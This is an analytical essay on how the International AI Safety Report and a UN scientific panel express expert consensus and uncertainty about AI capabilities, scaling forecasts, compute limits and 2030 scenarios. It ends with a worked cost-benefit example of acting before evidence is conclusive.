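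This imbalance matters more for decisions about using AI in public services than for safety policy. A ministry that reads the 2026 chapter on capabilities will have good reason to doubt a supplier's benchmark scores. It will have much less reason to think that poor prompts, missing tools or untrained staff may have caused a disappointing trial in its own offices, and that a second trial with better support might be worth the cost.

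## How the report words consensus, doubt and dissent

The International AI Safety Report usually shows how sure its writers are of a finding only through phrases such as "most experts agree" or "no strong evidence", so a ministry that relies on the report has to judge their confidence from the wording. No edition appears to tie these phrases to probabilities or to explain how its writers measured agreement among experts.

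### What the words cover

| What the words express | Example | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Broad scientific consensus" that AI has progressed rapidly on many tasks | Interim, May 2024 |
| Agreement | "Most experts agree" that AI can solve textbook mathematics and science problems | Interim, May 2024 |
| Disagreement | It is "debated" whether larger training runs have brought progress on causal reasoning | Interim, May 2024 |
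| Weak evidence | "No strong evidence" that current systems could help people to develop weapons | Interim, May 2024 |
| Likelihood | It is "likely feasible" to keep increasing training resources exponentially | January 2025 |
| Possibility | It is "plausible" that progress could slow, continue or accelerate | February 2026 |

The phrase "most experts agree" is most important for capabilities, because it introduces the lists of what AI can and cannot do. The interim report cites no survey to support it. Among the report's 75 contributors, "most" could mean anywhere from 38 to 74 people. The glossary defines "heuristic" and "semiconductors" but not "consensus" or "likely".

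Majority agreement on each item also doesn't guarantee majority agreement on the whole list. Suppose 60% of experts accept each of three items and 40% reject it. Because three times 40% is more than 100%, every expert could reject at least one item. "Most experts agree" would then be true of each item, even though no expert accepted the whole list.

"Debated" is similarly ambiguous, since it could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. Readers also can't tell from it whether the experts disagree because studies conflict, because there are hardly any studies, or because they define a term like "causal reasoning" differently. More research would help in the first two cases but not much in the third.

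"No strong evidence" is the easiest of these phrases to misread. It can mean that many good studies found nothing, or that hardly anyone looked. On biological weapons, the interim report used it in something close to the second sense. Bengio adds that few studies were available and that researchers had "scarcely assessed" future large-scale threats.

The later editions show why the difference matters. In January 2025, Bengio reported that in experiments an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing such weapons than experts with internet access, and that one company had raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This would have surprised an official who had read "no strong evidence"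 in 2024 as "probably safe" rather than "not yet properly tested".

The January 2025 edition is clearer about what isn't known, and ends its section on current capabilities with a list of the main evidence gaps. One is the lack of common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do with existing technology. Naming a specific gap is more useful to a government than calling the evidence "uncertain", because it identifies research to fund.

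### How climate scientists do it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, has a fixed vocabulary for certainty. Under its 2010 guidance note, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to judge their confidence in the finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and agreement is high.

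Where the evidence allows, authors also state how probable an outcome is, using words with fixed ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and authors should choose the narrowest term they can defend. Confidence and likelihood are separate judgements. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. If a finding has a likelihood but no confidence rating, readers can assume the authors' confidence is high or very high.

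The claim that leading AI models outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, shows what the scale would add. Readers could take it to mean any of the three claims below. The ratings are illustrative and based on evidence available in February 2026, and another assessor might reasonably change some of them.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
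|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models score higher on GPQA Diamond than specialists in each question's field | Medium | High | High | Very likely |
| They would also do so on new exam questions of equal difficulty | Medium | Medium | Medium | None given |
| They cannot yet carry out those specialists' research projects unaided | Limited | High | Medium | None given |

The evidence for the first claim is only medium because, although many models have taken the test, the comparison depends on limited data about human specialists. The second claim is less certain because some of the old questions may have been in the training data. Anyone filling in this table would notice that the three claims need different evidence, whereas the press release's broader wording lets a reader go from accepting the first claim to believing something like the opposite of the third.

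### Whether a field this young should use a scale

The best argument for fixed terms is that readers can later check how accurate they were. For example, an edition might call 40 separate findings "likely", and only 20 might turn out to be true. If each finding had a 66% chance of being true, about 26 should have been, and 20 or fewer would be true only about 3% of the time. The writers would then have good reason to think they had been overconfident. Readers can't check "plausible" in this way, since a statement that progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate will be correct whatever happens.

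The 2026 edition already contains a few numbers of this kind. Bengio and colleagues drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. The experts' forecasts for FrontierMath were too cautious, but readers can see roughly by how much because the forecasts included numbers and dates.

There is also a good case against a scale, because a probability only makes sense for a claim that someone could settle, and many statements about capabilities are too vague for that. Two experts could agree about everything an AI system has done and still disagree about whether it can "develop entirely novel complex ideas". Adding "very unlikely" to that phrase would make it look more precise without clarifying it.

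Ratings also take time to agree on, and the IPCC works on cycles of several years. OpenAI announced its o3 results within weeks of the writers finishing the January 2025 edition. A rating of "high confidence" on the limits of AI reasoning would have carried more authority than the prose did but gone out of date just as quickly. Agreement among experts may also be weaker evidence than a "high" rating suggests, because experts in a small field read the same papers and talk to one another.

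These objections apply more to probabilities than to ratings of evidence and agreement. Writers could rate the evidence for each main finding about current capabilities in a few words, and keep probabilities for predictions with a date and a clear test. In his closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he expected something close to this in the next edition, which would be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were, given their methods. The January 2025 edition has no regular system for grading findings, but it added the lists of evidence gaps, and in one list of growth rates it marks the figure for algorithms as having "higher uncertainty".

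### The UN panel's wording

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers much of the same ground, but its disclaimer says the content represents "a broad consensus" among the panel's 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The interim and January 2025 disclaimers of the International AI Safety Report state that it does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". The word "consensus" can therefore refer to 40 named people in the UN document, but in the International AI Safety Report it refers to a wider field that nobody has counted.

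The United Nations panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effects of AI on jobs, the risk of biological and chemical misuse, and whether rules for AI work in practice. None concerns what AI systems can do. The panel states the results of capability tests with few reservations, though it discusses problems with the tests elsewhere, including saturation and memorised answers. For example, it reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, without mentioning there that some of the official answers may be wrong.

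On jobs, the panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. Giving both findings is better than calling the effect "debated", because readers can see what the conflict is and start to think about its causes.

The panel's list of possible developments is much vaguer. It lists self-improving AI systems and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" under "long-term", without dates or probabilities. An official can't tell whether the members consider these developments probable or merely conceivable. The panel may be more precise in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

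Agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation because they are not fully independent. Bengio co-chairs the United Nations panel, and at least four other members, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, wrote for or advised one or more editions of the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites the 2026 edition as a source for several of its statements.

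### What experts agreed AI could not do

In May 2024, Bengio listed three things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. The next edition kept two of them and replaced the third. The UN panel's summary of remaining limitations allows a rough comparison with the summer of 2026:

| Subject | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Cannot do useful household tasks | Same | Still limited at interacting with physical systems |
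| False statements | Cannot reliably avoid them | Cannot consistently avoid them | Still limited at producing factual outputs |
| New ideas | Cannot develop entirely novel complex ones | Not listed | Not listed |
| Long projects | Not listed | Cannot carry them out independently | Still limited at complex or multi-step projects |

The entry on household robots has held up well. A robot vacuum cleaner does useful housework, but it doesn't count against the claim because it is built for one job. In January 2025, Bengio described new ways to train robots with less physical data, including one that turns videos of people into action plans for a robot. He expected such methods to ease the shortage of training data soon. The 2026 edition kept the claim, and the UN panel expects AI and robotics to merge only in the "medium term". But the panel's summary cites no robot tests, so it is weak evidence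 about the newest machines.

**False statements.** The change from "reliably" to "consistently" makes little difference, because neither edition states an acceptable error rate. A system that made a false statement in one answer out of 1,000 would have only a 37% chance of giving 1,000 answers without one. On a strict reading, this entry could stay on the list however much AI improved. An error rate would be more informative, and even a low one matters when so many people use these systems. Bengio and colleagues put the number using leading systems at 700 million a week. If each person asked one question a week, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 700,000 false answers a week.

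According to the United Nations panel, the problem persists because language models learn ways of changing a sentence, such as replacing a name or a date, that keep it fluent, but few of these changes also keep it true. "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" is correct, but it reads just as smoothly with the wrong year, 1913. Such errors can be dangerous in languages with little training data. The panel cites a machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

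The entry on novel complex ideas has aged worst, and it was always hard to test. Almost every new idea builds on older ones, so a sceptic can always deny that it is "entirely" novel. The 2026 edition brought back a narrower version, about problems that need "novel insight". By then a company had reported that AI had found new algorithms. The researchers who later rejected two papers by AI agents still rated one of them fairly original.

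The entry on long projects, which replaced the one on novel ideas, is easier to check because it depends on whether a project takes a skilled person several days. It is becoming outdated for well-defined programming, where METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can already complete tasks that take a person at least two working days, at a 50% success rate. For research, the two rejected papers suggest that the entry still held in the summer of 2026.

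### The objection from Ireland

The interim report had a formal procedure for dissent. The Chair and the secretariat shared a near-final version with the Expert Advisory Panel and tried to reach consensus. Members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a section at the end. The procedure did not cover the writers or the Senior Advisers, so readers can't learn from it what Arvind Narayanan or Stuart Russell would have changed.

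The report records objections from only one of the 32 panel members, Ciarán Seoighe, then at Science Foundation Ireland. He was concerned that its general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report describes the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken its influence on policymakers. In a second note, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

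He first objected to the impression the report leaves, and did not dispute any particular finding. This objection seems fairer to the chapters on risk than to the one on capabilities. The capabilities chapter pairs each of six skills with a limitation, such as creativity with hallucination (making things up), so a reader is unlikely to come away with an inflated view of AI. Much of the report's tone is explained by its scope, which covers risks and leaves out most benefits, but an official who reads nothing else on AI will still get a one-sided picture.

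The January 2025 edition contains passages that fit Seoighe's concern, though no edition answers him by name. Bengio writes there that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". He also warns that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and insists that people's choices will determine what happens. The interim report had already made the point about choices, but the warning about fatalism is close to what Seoighe had said was missing.

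The 2026 edition left human rights, the subject of Seoighe's second request, to bodies such as the United Nations panel. The panel's report then gave human rights its own section and recommended impact assessments throughout an AI system's life, which met much of his request.

Neither the January 2025 edition nor the 2026 edition lists a section for differing views in its contents. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", a sentence carried over almost unchanged from the interim report, but they don't say who disagrees about what. Seoighe was still on the panel, and he may have been satisfied with the changes or may have had nowhere to record his objections. The most visible sign of dissent since then is the United States' refusal to sign the 2026 edition.

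### Too alarmed, too cautious or too close to companies

The report has understated what AI can do more often than it has overstated it. The entry on novel ideas and the experts' forecast for FrontierMath are both examples. There are exceptions, such as the 2026 edition's claim that agents "reliably" complete half-hour tasks. But the report began with a list of things that AI couldn't do and left it out of date, which suggests that it wasn't written to frighten governments.

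The UN panel's report could draw the same complaint about tone as Bengio's interim report. The central warning on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The document itself devotes more space to benefits, with examples from medicine, teaching and farming, so the balance of the two reports differs more in the full texts than in the headlines.

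Reliance on companies is a more serious problem for the evidence on capabilities. Bengio kept company representatives from commenting on the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited them to contribute to the next edition because companies had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on risks. Both decisions are defensible, but keeping companies out of the review did not remove their influence on the evidence. Ten of the first 12 references in the interim report carry the asterisk for company work.

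The asterisk also misses some company work. The interim report applies its rule about company authors only to preprints (papers released before peer review). A paper in a journal or at a conference gets no asterisk, even if company staff wrote nearly all of it. The paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of molecules, has no asterisk because it appeared in *Nature*. The 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the Transformer has none either. Peer review is a good reason to trust such papers more, but it doesn't make their authors independent. A reader who counts asterisks will underestimate how much of the evidence comes from the companies.

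## Expert disagreement over the pace of future progress

The contributors to the International AI Safety Report agree on much of what AI can do now, but not on how quickly it will improve. In May 2024, Bengio wrote that experts disagreed even about the near future, with some expecting slow progress, others rapid progress and others extremely rapid progress. This range had not narrowed by February 2026, despite nearly two years of new evidence. Bengio and colleagues still considered anything from "incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration" plausible, and they found little agreement on which path was most likely.

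### What each side expects from scaling

The dispute is mainly about **scaling**, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Developers rely on it because of scaling laws. Researchers found these by training many models of different sizes and measuring how well each one predicted the next word in a text. A simple version is

*L* = *L*₀ + *k*/*C*^*a*

*L* is the model's average prediction error, *C* is the compute used in training, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers fit to the results. *L*₀ is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. If a tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the avoidable error, a hundredfold increase removes 19% and a 10,000-fold increase removes 34%. Under this formula, more compute always reduces the error, but each further 10% cut in the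 remaining avoidable error requires ten times as much compute.

Experts who expect rapid progress think past scaling brought real gains in understanding and reasoning. According to Bengio, they argue that much more compute, perhaps with moderate conceptual innovations, could produce AI that performs most cognitive tasks at a broadly human level or better.

Sceptics reply that current systems lack abilities such as causal reasoning, and that more of the same training won't supply them. Progress would then depend on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and hard to predict. Even a breakthrough might take years to have much effect, because developers have built their hardware, software and habits around existing methods. The Transformer's history gives this view some support, since no alternative had substantially and consistently outperformed it seven years after its introduction.

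Scaling laws can't settle the dispute, because they predict average error and not particular skills. Some skills have seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, although this can depend on how researchers measure them. Suppose a test consists of sums with ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will solve 0.6% of the sums. At 80% per digit it will solve 11%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. The score can therefore jump even when accuracy per digit improves steadily. Bengio cites research that found this effect for some skills, but forecasters can use the finding only if they know in advance which skill to track.

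In January 2025, Bengio noted that scaling laws had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute, and that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown "despite ongoing news reports". This is good evidence that prediction error will keep falling for a while, but weaker evidence that models will become more useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws.

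### Reasoning models as another route

The January 2025 report added inference-time compute to the possible sources of progress. Bengio described it as a potentially more effective kind of scaling, and a possible alternative if larger training runs brought diminishing returns.

By October 2025, new techniques applied after initial training and greater computing power during use had become central to the report's account of recent progress. One passage of the First Key Update says recent gains came "in significant part" from these methods, while its introduction says they "primarily" drove the advances. The first phrase could mean a third of the gains, while the second suggests more than half. Developers also kept building larger models. The four largest so far, measured by the size of the training run, all came out in 2025.

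Both sides can cite reasoning models as evidence. Sceptics can argue that progress needed a new method, while optimists can argue that the method gave developers another resource to scale. The optimists have the stronger argument, because they had allowed for moderate innovations and reinforcement learning was already an established technique.

This route also has a limit. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), predicted that growth in the compute used for reasoning training would slow by 2026, as that compute approached the total available for training. For example, if a developer starts by spending 1% of its training compute on reasoning and multiplies the amount by ten each year, it will use the whole budget after two years. From then on, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the budget. Some of the rapid progress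 of 2025 may therefore have been a one-off gain. However, the FrontierMath scores from September 2026 show no sign of a slowdown in mathematics.

### Data, chips, energy and money

The interim report names four possible limits on scaling, and the 2026 edition puts numbers on each of them:

| Limit | Interim report, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality online text might run short by 2030 | About 10¹³ tokens of such text exist, and some training sets are approaching that size |
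| Chips | Factories take three to five years to build | Chip supply could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030 |
| Energy | AI computing could use at least 70 terawatt-hours in 2026, about as much as Austria | The largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts |
| Money | Large technology companies could afford to scale up training runs 100 to 1,000 times | A leading run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion |

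According to Bengio, training on the same text four times works roughly as well as having four times as much text, but further repeats help less. Since training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, four passes would postpone a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. Video offers 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as high-quality text, but a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

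Models can also generate their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In medical research, checking an answer may take an experiment lasting months or years. A data shortage could therefore slow AI progress in medicine while progress in mathematics continued.

In January 2025, Bengio expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, about a quarter to a third of what Bengio and colleagues later estimated. They still think energy is unlikely to prevent scaling this decade, because new infrastructure in the United States should support runs of about 10 gigawatts. But the upper part of their estimated range is well above 10 gigawatts.

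The January report adds that chips have to exchange information during training. Some estimates suggest that this will make training runs impossible once they reach somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times the size of GPT-4's, and more chip factories wouldn't solve the problem. If the current trend continues, runs will reach the lower end of that range by 2030, so developers might soon need a workaround.

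Money may be the tightest limit. Bengio reports that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.35-fold a year. If the compute for the largest training run grows fivefold a year, as in the 2026 edition, its cost rises about 3.7-fold a year (5/1.35). A $500 million run would become a $25 billion run after three years and a $350 billion run after five. Developers could reduce these costs by training for longer or using less precise arithmetic, but investors would still need to expect enormous returns. Bengio and colleagues call uncertainty about investment a major reason AI capabilities are hard to predict.

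### The forecast for the end of 2026

In the interim report, Bengio wrote that if trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. A later passage gives the same range for compute but measures it from the largest models "currently published", as of May 2024.

The two starting points may explain the range. At the report's growth rate of fourfold a year, a 40-fold increase takes 2.7 years and a 100-fold increase takes 3.3 years. To finish by the end of 2026, a 40-fold increase would have to start in spring 2024 and a 100-fold increase in autumn 2023. In January 2025, Bengio dropped the lower figure and forecast an increase of roughly 100 times by the end of 2026, then 10,000 times by 2030.

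Testing the forecast requires a figure for how much compute the largest 2023 models used. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Bengio gives 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, the largest model with a publicly reported figure. He also says the leading models of the time took around a billion times as much compute to train as Word2vec, a small Google language model from 2013. Word2vec took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the leading models took about 3 × 10²⁵.

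| Baseline | Compute in FLOP | 40 times the baseline | 100 times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Leading models, from the Word2vec comparison | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Bengio and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data up to 2025, write that the largest training runs had "likely exceeded" 10²⁶ FLOP. That is at least ten times the Inflection-2 baseline but a little over three times the other one. If the largest run at the end of 2025 used exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth continued at four- to fivefold a year, the largest at the end of 2026 would use 4 to 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast would then barely come true on the smaller baseline and fail on the larger one. But 10²⁶ is a minimum, so the real figure could be considerably higher.

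Electricity supply provides a rough check on the forecasts. The interim report mentions a 960-megawatt data centre, which Bengio considered enough to train a model with around 100 times GPT-4's compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A training run at the top of the forecast range therefore looks physically possible, but this doesn't show that anyone has carried one out, because companies also use their data centres to serve customers and run experiments.

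Outsiders can't settle the question because most leading developers don't publish their training compute. They can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves and the length of training. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% of the speed for 60 days, it uses less than half as much, about 1.6 × 10²⁶. An outsider may be able to count the chips from satellite pictures or purchase records but still have to guess the share of speed achieved and the length of training.

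The baseline is uncertain for the same reason. GPT-4's compute is estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but with the interim report's factor-of-five margin for undisclosed models, it could be anywhere from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute could therefore need anywhere from 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The amount of compute used to train a model now indicates less about its capabilities than it did in 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet did better on a range of benchmarks. The company with the largest training run may no longer have the most capable model.

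The 2026 edition's projection will be harder to test because it gives two figures. The edition states in its key information that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but in its main text that current trends would make it about 3,000 times as large. Growing fivefold each year, compute would reach the first figure in three years (5³) and the second in about five (5⁵). The edition doesn't explain the difference. If both figures cover the five years from 2025, the earlier cost arithmetic gives about $14 billion for the largest training run under the first and $350 billion under the second.

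### Four scenarios for 2030

For the wider question of what AI will be able to do, Bengio and colleagues borrow four scenarios from the OECD paper:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of support | Larger training runs stop helping, or investment drops | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
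| Progress slows | They are useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | Scaling still helps, but returns fall and bottlenecks appear | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | They do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Compute, data and algorithms keep improving | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
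| Progress accelerates | They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | AI contributes more and more to AI research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues built the scenarios from published research, expert interviews, foresight exercises and extrapolated trends. They used information available up to October 2025 and assigned no probabilities. They considered the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress.

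The OECD paper's scenarios are not independent support for the International AI Safety Report. Of the nine outside experts the paper thanks by name, one is Bengio and six others are Senior Advisers to the Report's 2026 edition, whose writing team also contributed to the paper. The agreement between the two publications therefore shows mainly that the same group of experts was uncertain in both.

The historical comparisons make the scenarios easier to picture, but they aren't evidence for any scenario, because they were chosen when their outcomes were already known. An engineer in 1955 who plotted the speed of passenger aircraft would have seen a steep rise and could not have told from the curve that it was about to flatten.

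In the first scenario, capabilities stay close to their 2025 level. A year of new results has made this implausible for mathematics and programming, where scores have risen far above that level. A plateau in those fields would now have to begin from a higher point. There is much less evidence against a plateau in robotics.

### Forecasts with numbers

The 2026 edition reports probabilities for acceleration from a pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The study asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple its pace. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% for a world in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. Many evidently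 doubted that even such a capable system would speed up the whole field, perhaps because large experiments would still take time.

The institute's later panel considered artificial general intelligence in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which defines it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Combining the experts' two answers gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, though this is only an approximation because medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply.

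These dates suggest that the typical panellist doesn't expect the OECD's fourth scenario by 2030. But a median of 2050 still allows for a minority who expect it very soon, and experts have recently been too cautious, as in their FrontierMath forecasts. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert could still be too cautious about mathematics and right about general intelligence, since the definition covers many occupations where progress is much harder to test.

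The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects faster change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with every seven months in the 2026 edition. If AI could complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2025, five years of doubling every seven months would extend that length to about 190 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work. Doubling every 4.5 months would extend it to about 5,200 hours, or two and a half working years, and doubling every four months would extend it to about 16,000 hours, or eight working years.

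All three results simply continue a trend, but only the first resembles the OECD's "progress continues". The other two describe systems that could take on years of work at a time, which is closer to "progress accelerates". Experts therefore disagree about the future partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving now.

### Whether so wide a range is useful

A list of four plausible scenarios doesn't help a government decide how much to spend, because it gives no probabilities. Suppose preparations would cost $15 million now and would save $100 million if progress accelerated, but nothing otherwise. They would be worth the money if the chance of acceleration were above 15%. The AI experts in the pilot study put that chance at 20% and the superforecasters put it at 8%, so the decision depends on which group the government believes.

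The range is more useful for checking plans. A ten-year contract for office software might make sense only if AI stops improving, while a plan to cut staff next year might make sense only if AI improves very quickly. An official can see this by testing both plans against several scenarios, without knowing how likely each scenario is. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives policymakers five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

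To reduce the uncertainty, Bengio and colleagues suggest tracking test results on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of qualitatively new capabilities. These indicators would be more informative if forecasters first stated which results would change their minds. For example, a sceptic might agree that scaling works if the next tenfold increase in training compute improves performance on newly written office tasks by a stated amount, while an optimist might agree that scaling has stalled if performance does not improve at all.

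Researchers especially need better data on the rate of algorithmic innovation. Bengio and colleagues give a central estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year but can't rule out rates as low as twofold or as high as sixfold. Over four years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 16 at the lowest rate and about 1,300 at the highest. A rule that applies only to models above a fixed amount of training compute might work for years at the lowest rate but soon miss dangerous models at the highest.

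The most uncertain path is the one in which AI speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues say there is "minimal empirical understanding" of such feedback loops. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks, but outsiders cannot check this. A better test would randomly assign research projects within a laboratory to proceed with or without the newest model, then measure how long each took to reach a verified improvement. Such a test could be difficult to run, because many programmers in METR's trials no longer wanted to work without AI.

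Developers already have some of the missing information, such as how much compute they used for each training run. If they gave these figures to a trusted body, it could check the forecast for the end of 2026 almost immediately. It could also compare the size of each run with the gains that followed, which would give both sides of the scaling dispute much better evidence.

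## The evidence dilemma: acting before the evidence is conclusive

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts still disagree about how quickly it will improve. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on weak evidence may needlessly spend money and restrict a useful technology, but if it waits for strong evidence, harm may occur before it acts.

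The January 2025 edition states the dilemma most fully. Bengio writes that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI capabilities jump suddenly. His example of a fast-moving risk is cheating in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that spent that year collecting data on AI-written essays would have had its answer only after cheating was common. Bengio adds that while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether a risk will emerge or even already has.

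### How the wording changed

The interim report of May 2024 describes parts of the dilemma but doesn't appear to name it. It leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be. In it, Bengio also mentions that regulation may move more slowly than technology, and that some experts fear dangerous scientific abilities could arrive "before appropriate countermeasures are put in place". The January 2025 edition combined these concerns into a choice between two kinds of mistake and listed this choice among its key findings.

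The description of both mistakes changed again in February 2026:

| Passage | Danger of acting early | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Key findings, January 2025 | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may be impossible |
| Executive summary, February 2026 | Ineffective measures may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to potentially serious harm |
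| Introduction, February 2026 | Measures may be ineffective or even harmful | Societies may be vulnerable to potential risks |

The newer wording makes early action look worse by adding that a measure can do damage or be hard to remove. It also makes waiting look less risky, because these passages no longer mention that mitigation could become impossible. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the change, which may only reflect new writers and a wish for shorter sentences. But an official who compared the two editions could conclude that there was less reason to hurry in 2026, even though the newer edition reports more evidence of misuse.

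The 2026 edition explains more clearly where the dilemma comes from. Bengio and colleagues trace it to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that AI companies have and governments lack. They also point out that some problems would remain even with good evidence. For example, a company that doesn't pay for the harm its product causes to other people has too little reason to prevent it.

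### When acting early pays

The calculation below uses an invented example and invented figures. It does not come from the International AI Safety Report, which has no formula for weighing the two mistakes.

A government worries that criminals will soon use AI to imitate bank customers' voices on the telephone. It could require banks to call customers back before making large transfers. Four quantities matter:

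- *C* is the cost of the rule to banks and customers, $20 million.
- *p* is the probability that a wave of this fraud will come.
- *H* is the harm the fraud would do without the rule, $400 million.
- *s* is the share of that harm the rule would prevent if it began now, 50%.

If the government does nothing, the average loss is *pH*. If it acts now, it pays *C* and still suffers the part of the harm that the rule can't prevent, so the average loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*H*. Acting is cheaper than doing nothing when

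*p* > *C*/(*sH*) = 20/(0.5 × 400) = 10%

The words in the dilemma correspond to parts of this formula. A measure is "unnecessary" if the fraud never happens, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. It is "ineffective" if *s* is small. If the rule prevented only 25% of the harm, the threshold would rise to 20%. A "harmful" measure has a higher *C*. If the weaker rule also cost honest customers $20 million in delayed payments, the threshold would be 40%.

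The government has another option, which is to spend a year testing whether AI voices really fool bank staff. The test costs *T*, or $2 million. Assume for now that it always gives the right answer, and that the government introduces the rule only if the threat is real. By then criminals have had a year to organise, so the rule prevents only a share *r* of the harm, 30%. The average loss is *T* + *p*[*C* + (1 − *r*)*H*]. Here is how the three options compare, in millions of dollars:

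| Probability of the fraud | Do nothing | Test first | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **4** | 5 | 22 |
| 10% | 40 | **32** | 40 |
| 30% | 120 | 92 | **80** |

Acting now is better than testing first when

*p* > (*C* − *T*)/(*C* + (*s* − *r*)*H*) = 18/(20 + 80) = 18%

Testing is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *T*/(*rH* − *C*), which is 2%. With these figures, the government should do nothing below 2%, test first between 2% and 18%, and act at once above 18%.

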